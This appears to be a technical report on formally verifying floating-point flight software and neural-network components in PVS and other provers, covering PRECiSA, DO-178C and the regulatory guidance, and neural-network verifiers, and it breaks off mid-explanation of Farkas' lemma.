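PRECiSA (Program Round-off Error Certifier via Static Analysis) is a NASA tool that calculates how much a floating-point program's result can differ from the exact result. Moscato, Titolo and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The user supplies a function written in PVS and a range for each input.

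PRECiSA builds an expression for the error, one operation at a time. Each operation passes on the errors already in its inputs and adds a new one by rounding the result. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic requires basic operations to return the nearest available number, so the new error is at most half the gap between two neighbouring floating-point numbers. For the division in `tcoa`, if `s` and `v` may already be wrong by up to eₛ and eᵥ, the inherited error is at most

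(|v| eₛ + |s| eᵥ) / (v² − |v| eᵥ).

With s = 1000, v = −50 and both errors equal to 0.001, the bound is about 0.0004 seconds, on an estimate of 20 seconds. With v = −0.002, the estimate is 500,000 seconds and the bound is about the same, because an error of 0.001 could halve the speed and so double the time.

PRECiSA also considers every combination of branches that the exact and floating-point versions could take:

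| Exact version | Floating-point version | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Converging | Converging | The error of the division |
| Not converging | Not converging | 0 |
| Converging | Not converging | The difference between the true time and −1 |
| Not converging | Converging | The difference between −1 and the calculated time |

The two climbing aircraft belong in the bottom row. PRECiSA turns these expressions into numbers by calling Kodiak, a program that finds a guaranteed maximum for each by splitting the input ranges into smaller and smaller boxes. The bound for the whole function is the largest of the four.

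Finally, PRECiSA writes certificates, which are PVS lemmas stating that the error stays within the calculated bound, with commands to prove them. The proofs repeat Kodiak's search using a version of the algorithm that NASA has verified in PVS. A bug in PRECiSA or Kodiak could therefore make a proof fail, but it couldn't make PVS accept a false bound. Users must still trust PVS and trust that NASALib's definition of floating-point arithmetic matches what the chip does.

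Titolo and colleagues applied version 4.0 to part of DAIDALUS, NASA's detect-and-avoid software. When functions call other functions, the error expressions can become very large. The tool's original method timed out after five minutes on the function that checks vertical separation. The new version can replace each call with its worst possible error, and it bounded that function's error at 1.77 × 10⁻¹⁵. The largest bound for any numerical function in the module was about 10⁻⁷.

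### Detecting or avoiding unstable tests

A program can detect that a comparison is too close to call. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (2018) describes a way to rewrite programs so that they do this automatically. If the calculated product in `tcoa` may be wrong by up to `e`, the rewritten function works like this:

```
IF s * v < -e THEN -(s / v)
ELSIF s * v >= e THEN -1
ELSE warning
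ENDIF
```

For the climbing aircraft, `e` is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The calculated product of −5.55 × 10⁻¹⁴ lies between the two limits, so the program gives a warning instead of a wrong answer. A PVS proof shows that the method catches every unstable path. The method can also give false warnings when the product is close to zero but rounding has not changed its sign. Somebody must decide what the aircraft should do after a warning, because a collision avoidance system still has to give an answer.

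Compact Position Reporting (CPR), which aircraft use to broadcast their positions, needs a different solution because every position must produce a message. The algorithm relies on rounding down to a whole number, so a tiny error can turn 2 into 1.9999999999, which rounds down to 1. This helps explain why the standard formula gave so many wrong answers in single precision.

Dutle and colleagues first rearranged the formulas to make them less sensitive. They then used PVS to prove that, in exact arithmetic, the new formulas are equivalent to those in the standard. Finally, they used Frama-C, an analysis tool for C programs, to prove that two C programs correctly implement the new formulas. One program uses double-precision numbers and the other uses only 32-bit integers. These are the reference implementations mentioned in the previous section, and the proofs connect their source code to the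 published algorithm.

NASA's researchers have done something similar for geofences. Rounding can make a point-in-polygon test give the wrong answer even if the point is far from every edge. In the earlier diamond example, a tiny error at the top corner could change the number of edges counted for a point at the centre. *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm* (2019) replaces counting edges with the winding number, the number of times the boundary goes around the point. This calculation also has unstable tests, so the team generated a program with built-in warnings. They used Frama-C and PVS to prove that if the program finishes without a warning, its answer is the same as in exact arithmetic.

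### From PVS to C, and from C to the aircraft

Generating code automatically avoids mistakes like those in PolyCARP, but the generator may have bugs too. SRI's PVS2C translates the executable part of the PVS language into C. Its users have to trust the translation or test the generated C against PVSio, as in MINERVA.

The toolchain that NASA applied to the DAIDALUS module makes the generated code easier to check. According to Titolo and colleagues, the C code comes with warnings for unstable tests and with contracts, which are formal comments stating how far each result may be from its exact value. Frama-C turns the contracts into theorems, and PVS can prove those that automatic methods can't. If the generator wrote `s + v` where the model has `s * v`, the proof should fail. However, this protection depends on the contracts, which the same toolchain writes. A person should at least check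 that the contract for the main function refers to the right PVS definition.

The C code still has to go through a compiler. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. This is usually more accurate, but the result may differ from the one analysed, which can matter when the program compares two nearly equal numbers. Engineers can turn such optimisations off. They can also use CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct in Coq, not PVS.

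Faulty hardware can also make a proven program give wrong results. Even a perfect proof about a C program that divides two numbers would not have prevented wrong answers on a faulty Pentium. Sensor errors are another problem. Even the version of DAIDALUS that allows for them relies on engineers to establish how large they can be, which is only possible by measurement.

### What DO-178C asks for

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for approval. It sets five levels according to how bad the effects of a failure could be, from level A for failures that could cause a catastrophe to level E for those with no effect on safety. DO-178C lists objectives for the development process, 71 of them at level A, and does not require developers to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, which Butler and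 Finelli showed to be infeasible by testing.

Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to requirements. They review each stage against the one before and write tests from the requirements. They also measure how much of the program's logic the tests exercise. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For an alert that sounds when an aircraft is near and closing, three tests are enough: near and closing, near but not closing, and closing but not near.

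Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss important inputs. Two ordinary pairs of aircraft, one converging and one not, would exercise both branches of `tcoa`, but neither test would show what happens when the relative speed is almost zero.

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, explains how formal proof can replace some reviews and tests. The developer must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify every assumption, and show that the method never reports a property as true when it might be false. If proof replaces tests of the code, the developer must also show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended behaviour. A proof about source code counts as evidence about the compiled program only if the developer shows that compilation preserves the property. The developer must always run some tests on the real hardware.

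PVS seems best suited to the early objectives, such as showing that requirements are consistent and algorithms accurate. This work can catch errors like those in the CPR standard, which testing code against a faulty requirement would not expose. Proofs about code need help from tools like Frama-C. PVS also has no small kernel, which makes it harder to argue that it does not give false results. A tool whose answers replace a required check may need formal approval, known as qualification.

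There appears to be no public record of an approved aircraft product whose developer claimed certification credit for a PVS proof. Airbus set a precedent for proof in general when it used a tool called Caveat to replace some unit tests of its flight software with proofs. For PVS, the closest cases in aviation are DAIDALUS and CPR, where RTCA adopted NASA's code as reference implementations. That makes the code a good starting point for manufacturers, but each must still get its own product approved. The Darlington shutdown software is probably the nearest precedent for regulatory use of PVS, although it had to satisfy a nuclear regulator rather than DO-178C.

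## Why do learned components not fit this way of working?

Engineers can extend a proof from a requirement to running code only if somebody can say what each part of the code is for. Nobody can do this for a neural network's weights. How much this matters depends on what the network does, as two examples at opposite extremes show.

The first example is a controller from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call it the oldest benchmark for network verifiers, which are automatic tools that prove or refute properties of networks. Its five inputs are the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". The second example is a network that uses a camera image from an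 aircraft on a runway to estimate the aircraft's distance to the centreline.

### Requirements for a camera

The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu software wrote nine properties for its controller. One is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving closer, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". In PVS, this could be:

```
not_clear: LEMMA
  FORALL (e: encounter):
    ahead(e) AND approaching(e) IMPLIES advice(e) /= clear
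```

An `encounter` is a record of the five inputs. `ahead` and `approaching` have ordinary definitions. For example, `ahead` means a bearing within 0.06 radians of the aircraft's nose. The formula would work equally well for a handwritten controller.

The camera network is harder. PVS can define an image as a function from pixel positions to brightness, and even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is just 10,000 numbers. The requirement might be that the estimate is within half a metre of the truth:

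```
accurate: LEMMA
  FORALL (i: image): abs(estimate(i) - offset(i)) <= 0.5
```

The problem is defining `offset`, the true distance to the centreline in a given image. The definition would have to pick out a painted line from 10,000 brightness values, in any light and despite tyre marks and puddles, and a definition that did so would make the network unnecessary.

Leaving `offset` uninterpreted doesn't help. The lemma would then have to hold for every function from images to numbers, including one that always differs from the network's estimate by a metre, so it would be false for every network. A correct `offset` may not exist, because in thick fog an aircraft 1 metre from the centreline and another 3 metres from it could produce the same image.

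Researchers often prove robustness instead, which means that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. For a network f and a particular image x₀, Cordeiro and colleagues define it as

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ, for every x,

where ‖ ‖ measures the size of a difference, and ε and δ are small constants. PVS can express this because it doesn't mention runways. But a network that answers "0 metres" for every image is perfectly robust and useless. The property also covers only images close to x₀. Proving it around every training image covers many small regions, but nobody can calculate how many of the images a camera will actually produce fall inside them.

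*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA memorandum, describes another approach, in which researchers look for a pattern of values inside the network that corresponds to a concept such as "a runway is visible". They replace the concept in the requirement with that pattern, so that a verifier can check the requirement. However, only tests on images can show that the pattern corresponds to a visible runway.

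This objection is much weaker for networks with a few physical inputs. The nine ACAS Xu properties are still incomplete, since the one above would allow a left turn when only a right turn is safe. But some networks replace an existing algorithm, which can serve as a complete specification. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a small network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The requirement could limit how much the network's output may differ from the algorithm's.

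Even with physical inputs, someone must define which combinations can occur, a set engineers call the operational design domain. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* says the usual practice is to take the range of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values within those ranges. Suppose the inputs are altitude and air temperature. In a standard atmosphere, the temperature falls from 15 °C at sea level to −56.5 °C at 11,000 metres. The allowed combinations then include −56.5 °C at sea level, where a verifier may report a failure that could never happen in flight.

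Liu, who works at Collins Aerospace, proposes using the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the observed points, as the domain. This excludes arctic temperatures at sea level unless the data contain them. It can still include impossible combinations if the true relationship is curved, and it leaves out real conditions more extreme than any in the data. In PVS, this domain would be a predicate subtype.

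### Behaviour that nobody asked for

DO-178C requires developers to trace code to requirements, partly to show that the program does nothing unintended. Reviewers can't trace a network's weights to requirements. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree.

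A very small network shows how this can hide a fault. Suppose the output should equal the input for all inputs from 0 to 2,000, and training produces

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 50 × ReLU(x − 1000).

The network is correct up to 1,000, but for an input of 1,010 it returns 1,510. A single test with x = 500 runs every line of the code and exercises both outcomes of the comparison inside ReLU, because the first ReLU receives a positive number and the second a negative one. In a handwritten program, the same fault would probably be a branch beginning `IF x > 1000`. A reviewer would ask which requirement the branch came from, and a coverage tool would report that no test had reached it.

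The fault is easy to see here because the network has only two ReLUs. In a real network, a fault could result from hundreds of weights, none of which looks unusual. Testing every combination of active and inactive ReLUs is also impossible, since 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A proof can succeed where review and coverage fail, because it doesn't depend on what the weights mean. A verifier trying to prove that f(x) = x for every x from 0 to 2,000 would find the fault and return an input such as 1,010. A proof of the ACAS Xu property rules out "clear of conflict" for every encounter that the property describes. If the requirements fully determine the correct output, proving them rules out unintended behaviour.

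The camera network has no such requirements, so its developers have to rely on data. Agogino and colleagues treat each training example as an instance of a requirement, such as that the answer for this image should be 2 metres. They consider it easy to trace data back to the conditions in which the aircraft will fly when the inputs are values such as airspeed and altitude, but they call traceability a known gap for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. Examples also don't specify what the network should do with an image that differs from all of them.

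### The verified network and the one on board

Engineers normally train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the aircraft's own hardware. A verifier usually works on a third version, in a file format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), and treats its numbers as exact real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues list many ways in which these versions can differ:

| Source of difference | What can change |
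|---|---|
| Conversion to ONNX | A person or an unverified program may translate an operation wrongly |
| Quantisation | Small integers replace the original weights |
| Runtime library | The software may merge layers or choose a different algorithm for the same operation |
| Parallel hardware | The order of additions may vary |

The order matters because floating-point numbers round after every operation. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, so

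(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

An ONNX file doesn't specify the order of floating-point operations, so it doesn't fully determine what the network will calculate. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who searched for inputs on which a floating-point network violates a property that a verifier had proved for real-number arithmetic. They also cite Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with hidden malicious behaviour that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

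Quantisation makes larger changes. If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to multiples of 1/127, which fit into 8 bits, each weight can change by up to 1/254, or about 0.004. For a neuron with a thousand inputs all equal to 1, the weighted sum could change by almost 4. Most of the errors would normally cancel out, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

Some of these problems have good solutions. Suppose a proof in exact arithmetic shows that another piece of advice always beats "clear of conflict" by at least 0.01 in the network's scores. If rounding changes each score by at most 0.001, their order stays the same and the theorem still applies. PRECiSA calculates such error bounds for ordinary numerical programs. ReLU also causes less trouble than the unstable tests in the previous section. If rounding turns a tiny positive number into a negative one, ReLU returns 0 instead of the tiny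 number, so the result barely changes. The final choice between pieces of advice is an unstable test, though, so it needs a margin like the 0.01 above.

Another option is to verify the quantised network itself. Integer addition gives the same result in any order if no total is too large to store. Dutle and colleagues similarly used an integer version of the position-reporting algorithm. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifying quantised networks requires different methods from the ones mainstream verifiers use.

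A more basic problem is that nobody has given the operations in the ONNX format a complete mathematical definition. For convolution, the main operation in many image networks, Cordeiro and colleagues found only a one-sentence description with no formula. Without such a definition, a user cannot prove that a PVS model of the network matches the ONNX file.

A working group called Safe ONNX, or SONNX, is trying to solve this. Its members include Airbus, Thales and the software company Critical Software. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes two of the group's papers, both accepted at conferences in 2026. One defines network operations at two levels, first as mathematics and then as an implementation, and proves that the implementation matches the mathematics. C code can then be extracted from the implementation. The other does the same for the graph that determines how the operations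 fit together. The mathematical level allows the operations to run in different orders, and the proof shows that the implementation always gives one correct result.

The group intends other developers to test their faster implementations against this reference version, as in NASA's MINERVA process. Such testing would find many errors but would not prove the faster versions correct. PVS users would still have to define the operations in PVS themselves, and the Safe ONNX definitions would be a natural starting point.

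### Retraining

PVS proofs often remain valid when a design changes. For example, a designer can widen the data in the processor described earlier without proving anything again. But a theorem about a trained network covers only one set of weights. Training on a few more images can change all of them, and the old proof then doesn't apply to the new network. Even retraining on the same data usually gives different weights, because training starts from random numbers and may take the examples in a different order.

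If the proof about the aircraft uses only the conditions in the network's type, as the proof with the unknown controller `climb` did, it remains valid after retraining. Engineers then only have to show that the new network meets those conditions. A network verifier does this without human help, so checking a small network mostly takes computer time.

When a PVS proof about a handwritten algorithm fails, the unproved goal often shows the engineer which line to fix. A neural network has no such line, but developers can retrain it with a penalty for violating the property. Retraining makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so they still have to verify the result. Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that weak links between verification and training were a persistent gap.

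A network that keeps learning during flight would be a much more serious problem, because its weights could change after every check. Aviation authorities currently avoid this problem by concentrating on networks whose weights stay fixed in service.

### When conditions change

Developers usually measure a network's accuracy on test images that they kept out of the training data. The result predicts performance in service only if the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will encounter.

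Suppose the camera network makes a serious error on 1% of images in ordinary light and 20% when the sun is low. If 5% of the test images have a low sun, the measured error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

An airline then uses the network in a northern winter, when 40% of the images have a low sun. The error rate rises to

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%.

Only the proportions of the different kinds of image have changed, while the network and each kind of image are the same. Conditions missing from the data, such as snow on the runway, could have a much larger effect.

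A proof that covers every input in a region avoids the first problem, because it holds regardless of how often each input occurs. The ACAS Xu property, for example, holds for head-on encounters whether they are common or rare. The remaining risk is an input outside the region. With five physical inputs, a program can detect such an input by checking a few inequalities. The system can then switch to a trusted controller, which is called runtime assurance.

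The same check is much harder for a camera. A developer can list the permitted conditions, such as daylight, dry tarmac and visibility of at least a kilometre, but a program has to recognise them from the image or other sensors. The list may also be incomplete. If nobody thought of fresh tyre marks, the training data and the monitor may both fail to account for them. Agogino and colleagues name an incomplete description of the operating domain as one cause of unexpected inputs, along with poor data collection and failure to filter out unsuitable inputs.

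### What aviation authorities ask for at the end of 2026

No authority has yet decided what evidence is enough for a learned component whose failure could be catastrophic. Published and draft guidance mainly covers less critical uses and generally treats formal methods as one way to provide evidence, not as a requirement.

Agogino and colleagues wrote their NASA memorandum to inform the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry. It is advisory because NASA does not certify aircraft. It covers fixed networks trained on labelled examples and lists evidence about the operating conditions, requirements, data, performance, design and verification. Agogino and colleagues deliberately leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk.

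The memorandum gives formal methods a larger role than the other documents do, including checking requirements before anyone trains a network. Agogino and colleagues distinguish consistent requirements, which a system can meet all together in at least one situation, from realisable ones, which it can meet whatever its surroundings do. The first version of `climb` was consistent but not realisable, which showed up in PVS as a false existence TCC. NASA's FRET can also check realisability. The memorandum also recommends solvers for proving robustness, but warns that network size limits formal verification.

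The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance, but its new rules are still proposals. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first exclude learned components at the two most critical assurance levels, A and B. EASA (2026) says that a proposed Issue 3, published in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and more autonomous systems. The consultation closed on 12 August.

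EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the rules for each area of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the 2025 specifications as a proposal. EASA also advised authorities in that paper to ask how developers chose their data, how they verified the model, and how they will detect changes in the data after the system enters service.

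EASA has also tested formal methods directly in ForMuLA, a joint project with Collins Aerospace, and found that they could help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance staff use its output on the ground, so the project shows that the methods can work on an industrial network but not that they are ready for flight control. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

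The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, which could become the machine-learning counterpart of DO-178C. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). It is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting information to follow in June 2027.

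Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing before the latest delay, say that the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. The draft adds a development cycle for data, training and model verification to the existing ones for systems and software. It also requires developers to show that the network keeps its performance on the aircraft's hardware. By their account, developers must verify the trained model against its requirements, but the standard does not require formal proof for any particular task.

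The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It sets out principles instead of detailed rules, and Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that it has no timetable. The FAA wants to use existing processes where they work, start with less critical functions and learn from individual projects. One such project is the Collins cruising-altitude function, which is at level D and gives a recommendation that a pilot decides whether to follow. Collins and the FAA agreed on how to show that the function complies with the regulations, using evidence about the network's design, training data and test performance.

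The FAA has also told the industry which properties of a trained network it expects developers to specify and demonstrate. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Formal proof could help most in demonstrating sensitivity and behaviour, while expected error and confidence are statistical. The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network. This is a reason to use proof, because a theorem about the final weights is evidence about the network itself.

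## How could a fact about a neural network be established in PVS?

A PVS user who needs a fact about a network, such as a limit on its output, could define the network in PVS and prove the fact like any other theorem. Alternatively, a network verifier could search for a proof and write a certificate, which a program proved correct in PVS would check. Defining the network in PVS needs no other tool, but the proofs soon become too long. Certificates could work for larger networks, but nobody appears to have published a PVS checker for them, and the closest examples come from other provers.

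### A network with two neurons

The following network has one input, two ReLUs and one output:

```
small_network: THEORY
BEGIN
  relu(z: real): nonneg_real = IF z > 0 THEN z ELSE 0 ENDIF

  net(x: real): real = relu(x) - relu(2 * x - 1)

  bounded: LEMMA
    FORALL (x: real):
      0 <= x AND x <= 1 IMPLIES 0 <= net(x) AND net(x) <= 1/2
END small_network
```

The lemma states that the output stays between 0 and 0.5 for every input from 0 to 1. To see why, note that `relu(x)` is just x, because x is never negative here. The other ReLU is zero until x reaches 0.5, and equals 2x − 1 from then on. The output y is therefore

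- y = x for x between 0 and 0.5
- y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x for x between 0.5 and 1.

It rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0.

A PVS proof can follow the same argument. `grind` splits the goal according to whether the input to each ReLU is positive, which leaves only linear inequalities. Two ReLUs give at most four cases, but each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so this approach fails long before 300 ReLUs. Avoiding most of the cases requires good bounds on the input to each ReLU.

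### Why simple bounds fail

Interval arithmetic, which PVS already supports, is the cheapest way to bound a network. For x in [0, 1], `relu(x)` is in [0, 1]. The input to the other ReLU, 2x − 1, is in [−1, 1], so its output is also in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives

[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1],

which is four times as wide as the true range. As with x(1 − x) earlier, the calculation ignores the connection through x. It allows the first neuron to output 1, which requires x = 1, while the second outputs 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5.

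Splitting the input at 0.5 makes the result exact for x in [0, 0.5], where the second ReLU is always zero, but not for x in [0.5, 1]. There, the first ReLU is in [0.5, 1] and the second in [0, 1], so the calculated output is in [−0.5, 1]. Cutting this half into pieces of width w gives [−w, 0.5 + w], which approaches the true range as w shrinks but never equals it.

The remedy, as in affine arithmetic, is to keep each neuron's output as a formula for as long as possible. On the upper half, simplifying x − (2x − 1) to 1 − x before calculating an interval gives the exact range, [0, 0.5].

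Formulas can even remove the need to split. Methods based on an algorithm called CROWN bound each ReLU by straight lines. Let s stand for 2x − 1, which is between −1 and 1. On that interval, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so

ReLU(s) ≤ (s + 1)/2 = x, and therefore y ≥ x − x = 0.

The graph also lies on or above the line αs for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 1/2,

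ReLU(s) ≥ s/2 = x − 1/2, and therefore y ≤ x − (x − 1/2) = 1/2.

The two lines prove the lemma without splitting into cases. The slope α matters, because α = 0 and α = 1 each give an upper bound no better than 1. A version of this method called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

| Method | Calculated range of y |
|---|---|
| Intervals, no split | −1 to 1 |
| Intervals, split at 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
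| Intervals, pieces of width 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lines with α = 0 or α = 1, no split | 0 to 1 |
| Lines with α = 1/2, no split | 0 to 0.5 |
| Exact formulas, split at 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

Straight-line bounds can be too loose because they bound each neuron separately. For example, a network that calculates ReLU(2x − 1) in two neurons and subtracts one from the other always outputs 0, but the lines allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that the triangle between the upper line and the ReLU graph is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Better lines for a single neuron therefore cannot solve this problem. Splitting the input range at x = 0.5 solves it, because on each side both neurons follow the same linear formula and cancel out.

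A verifier has to split only on unstable ReLUs, whose inputs may be either positive or negative in the region under study. In the small network, `relu(x)` is stable and the other ReLU is unstable. Shrinking the region usually makes more ReLUs stable, so proving that a network gives the same answer for tiny changes to one image can be much easier than proving something about all the encounters an aircraft might have. If 40 ReLUs remain unstable, there could still be 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion.

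Training networks so that interval arithmetic can verify them helps, but it has limits. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any ReLU network that classifies a certain set of three points on a line, there is a true robustness property that interval arithmetic cannot prove. They also studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs that classify points two units apart with alternating labels. For nine or more points, interval arithmetic cannot prove that any such network keeps the label the same within half a unit of each point, although networks that do so exist.

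### What exists in PVS

NASA has some of the parts needed to define larger networks. According to his NASA staff page, John V Siratt, a computer scientist at Langley, wrote NASALib's general library of matrices and vectors, whose entries can be real, fixed-point or floating-point numbers, or text. The same definition of a network could then be used both for proofs in exact arithmetic and for studying rounding.

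Siratt also leads work on tools for verifying convolutional networks, as part of a project on drones that respond to emergencies. The tools include a model of convolution written in PVS and Typed Racket, a programming language related to Lisp. No paper on this model appears to have been published, nor any theorem that applies it to a trained network. NASA also credits Siratt with theoretical results about what ReLU classifiers of any depth can express. Such results concern whole classes of networks and do not show that a particular network is safe.

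Convolution slides a short list of weights along the input. With ten inputs and three weights, a one-dimensional version in PVS could be:

```
conv(x: [below(10) -> real], w: [below(3) -> real])
    (i: below(8)): real =
  w(0) * x(i) + w(1) * x(i + 1) + w(2) * x(i + 2)
```

`below(10)` is the type of whole numbers from 0 to 9, so `x` has ten entries. There are eight outputs because the window fits in eight positions. If someone declared ten outputs, PVS would generate a TCC that is false, since the window would read beyond the end of the input in the last two positions.

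Many networks do produce ten outputs by adding zeros at the ends of the input, which requires a different definition. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TORCHLEAN* that a certificate based on the wrong convention for adding zeros is still valid, but for a different network. Type checking can catch a mismatch in size, but not zeros added at the wrong end.

### Networks in Isabelle, Coq and Lean

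Other provers have more published work on neural networks. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) defines networks in Isabelle/HOL both as graphs of individual neurons and as sequences of layers. It represents the layers with lists, which are better for running and verifying a particular network, and with matrices, which are better for general theorems. Brucker and Stell prove that the list and matrix versions are equivalent, so a user can prove a general theorem about matrices and apply it to a network stored as lists.

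Their library also imports networks trained with TensorFlow.js, a machine-learning tool. It reads a network's structure from one file and its weights from another, then defines the network in Isabelle. The examples are small, such as a network that classifies lines on a grid. They show that a trained network can be defined in a prover like any other object, but not that the proofs would work on a network of useful size.

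Aleksandrov and Völlinger took a different approach in Coq. A network made only of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise affine, meaning that one can divide its inputs into regions and describe it in each region by a formula Mx + b. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, wrote a program that turns such a network into a list of regions and formulas, and proved that the list always represents the same function as the network. For the small network above, the list could be:

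| Region | Formula |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x |
| x ≥ 0.5 | 1 − x |

The regions overlap at their edges, so the program also needs a proof that neighbouring formulas agree there. For instance, both formulas give 0.5 at x = 0.5.

To combine two layers, the program rewrites the later layer's conditions in terms of the earlier layer's inputs. If the later layer has the condition s ≤ 0 and the earlier layer calculates s = 2x − 1, the new condition is 2x ≤ 1. The program does this for every pair of regions, including pairs that turn out to be empty. Coq can then apply its linear arithmetic procedure to each region, much as `assert` would in PVS.

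The result is easy to reason about but can be enormous. A single layer of 50 ReLUs divides its inputs into 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. Aleksandrov and Völlinger present Coq as a fallback for problems that automatic tools fail to solve. This seems realistic only if those tools have already reduced the problem to a few regions.

TorchLean, which George and colleagues built in Lean, is the most ambitious of these projects. A user defines a network once, in a style similar to that of the machine-learning library PyTorch, and Lean can then use that same definition to run the network, train it or calculate bounds on it. This addresses the problem that the network a verifier analyses may differ from the one that runs. Numbers in the definition can be exact reals, intervals or a bit-by-bit model of single-precision floating point.

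The published results show how much the choice of bounds matters. George and colleagues tried to prove 30 properties of networks that classify handwritten digits:

| Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic in Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN in Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with adjustable slopes in Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN on an ordinary processor, outside Lean | 13 | 8.39 s |
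| α-CROWN on a graphics processor, outside Lean | 13 | 7.67 s |

Interval arithmetic proved none of the properties, as expected from the small network. The external program proved more than twice as many as Lean did, but Lean would have to repeat the calculations before those answers counted as checked.

For speed, Lean ran these calculations with the computer's own floating-point numbers, which its kernel cannot reason about. Anyone who relies on the six properties must therefore trust the floating-point code as well as the kernel. The exact model of floating point avoids this but is slow. In another experiment, one stage of training a controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in Lean with the exact model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

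### Letting a network verifier search

Most of a network verifier's work is finding which cases to consider and which bounds to calculate. A proof needs only the successful choices, so the search can run outside PVS. More than a dozen such verifiers exist, and Cordeiro and colleagues name Marabou, αβ-CROWN and PyRAT as examples.

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. If it finds one, anyone can check it by running the network on it. For the ACAS Xu property `not_clear`, a counterexample would be a head-on encounter for which the network outputs "clear of conflict".

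An answer of "no counterexample exists" is harder to check. PVS could accept it without proof, as it accepts MetiTarski's answers. But verifiers are large programs, and most calculate in floating point, so a bug or a rounding error could make them miss a counterexample. Proving a verifier correct would be extremely difficult. If the verifier also produces a certificate for its answer, only the much smaller program that checks the certificate has to be correct.

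ACAS Xu was also the test case for Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It proved properties of networks ten times as large as any that earlier methods had verified. Marabou also starts with the linear part of the problem. If that part has no solution, there is no counterexample. If Marabou finds a solution that also agrees with every ReLU, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou splits on a ReLU and tries each case.

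### Farkas' lemma

Each case that Marabou rules out is a set of linear equations and inequalities with no solution. Farkas' lemma explains how to prove this briefly. Take the upper half of the small network, where x is at least 0.5 and y = 1 − x, and suppose that y could be greater than 0.5. Moving everything to one side gives

x − 0.5 ≥ 0
y − 0.5 > 0
1 − x − y = 0.

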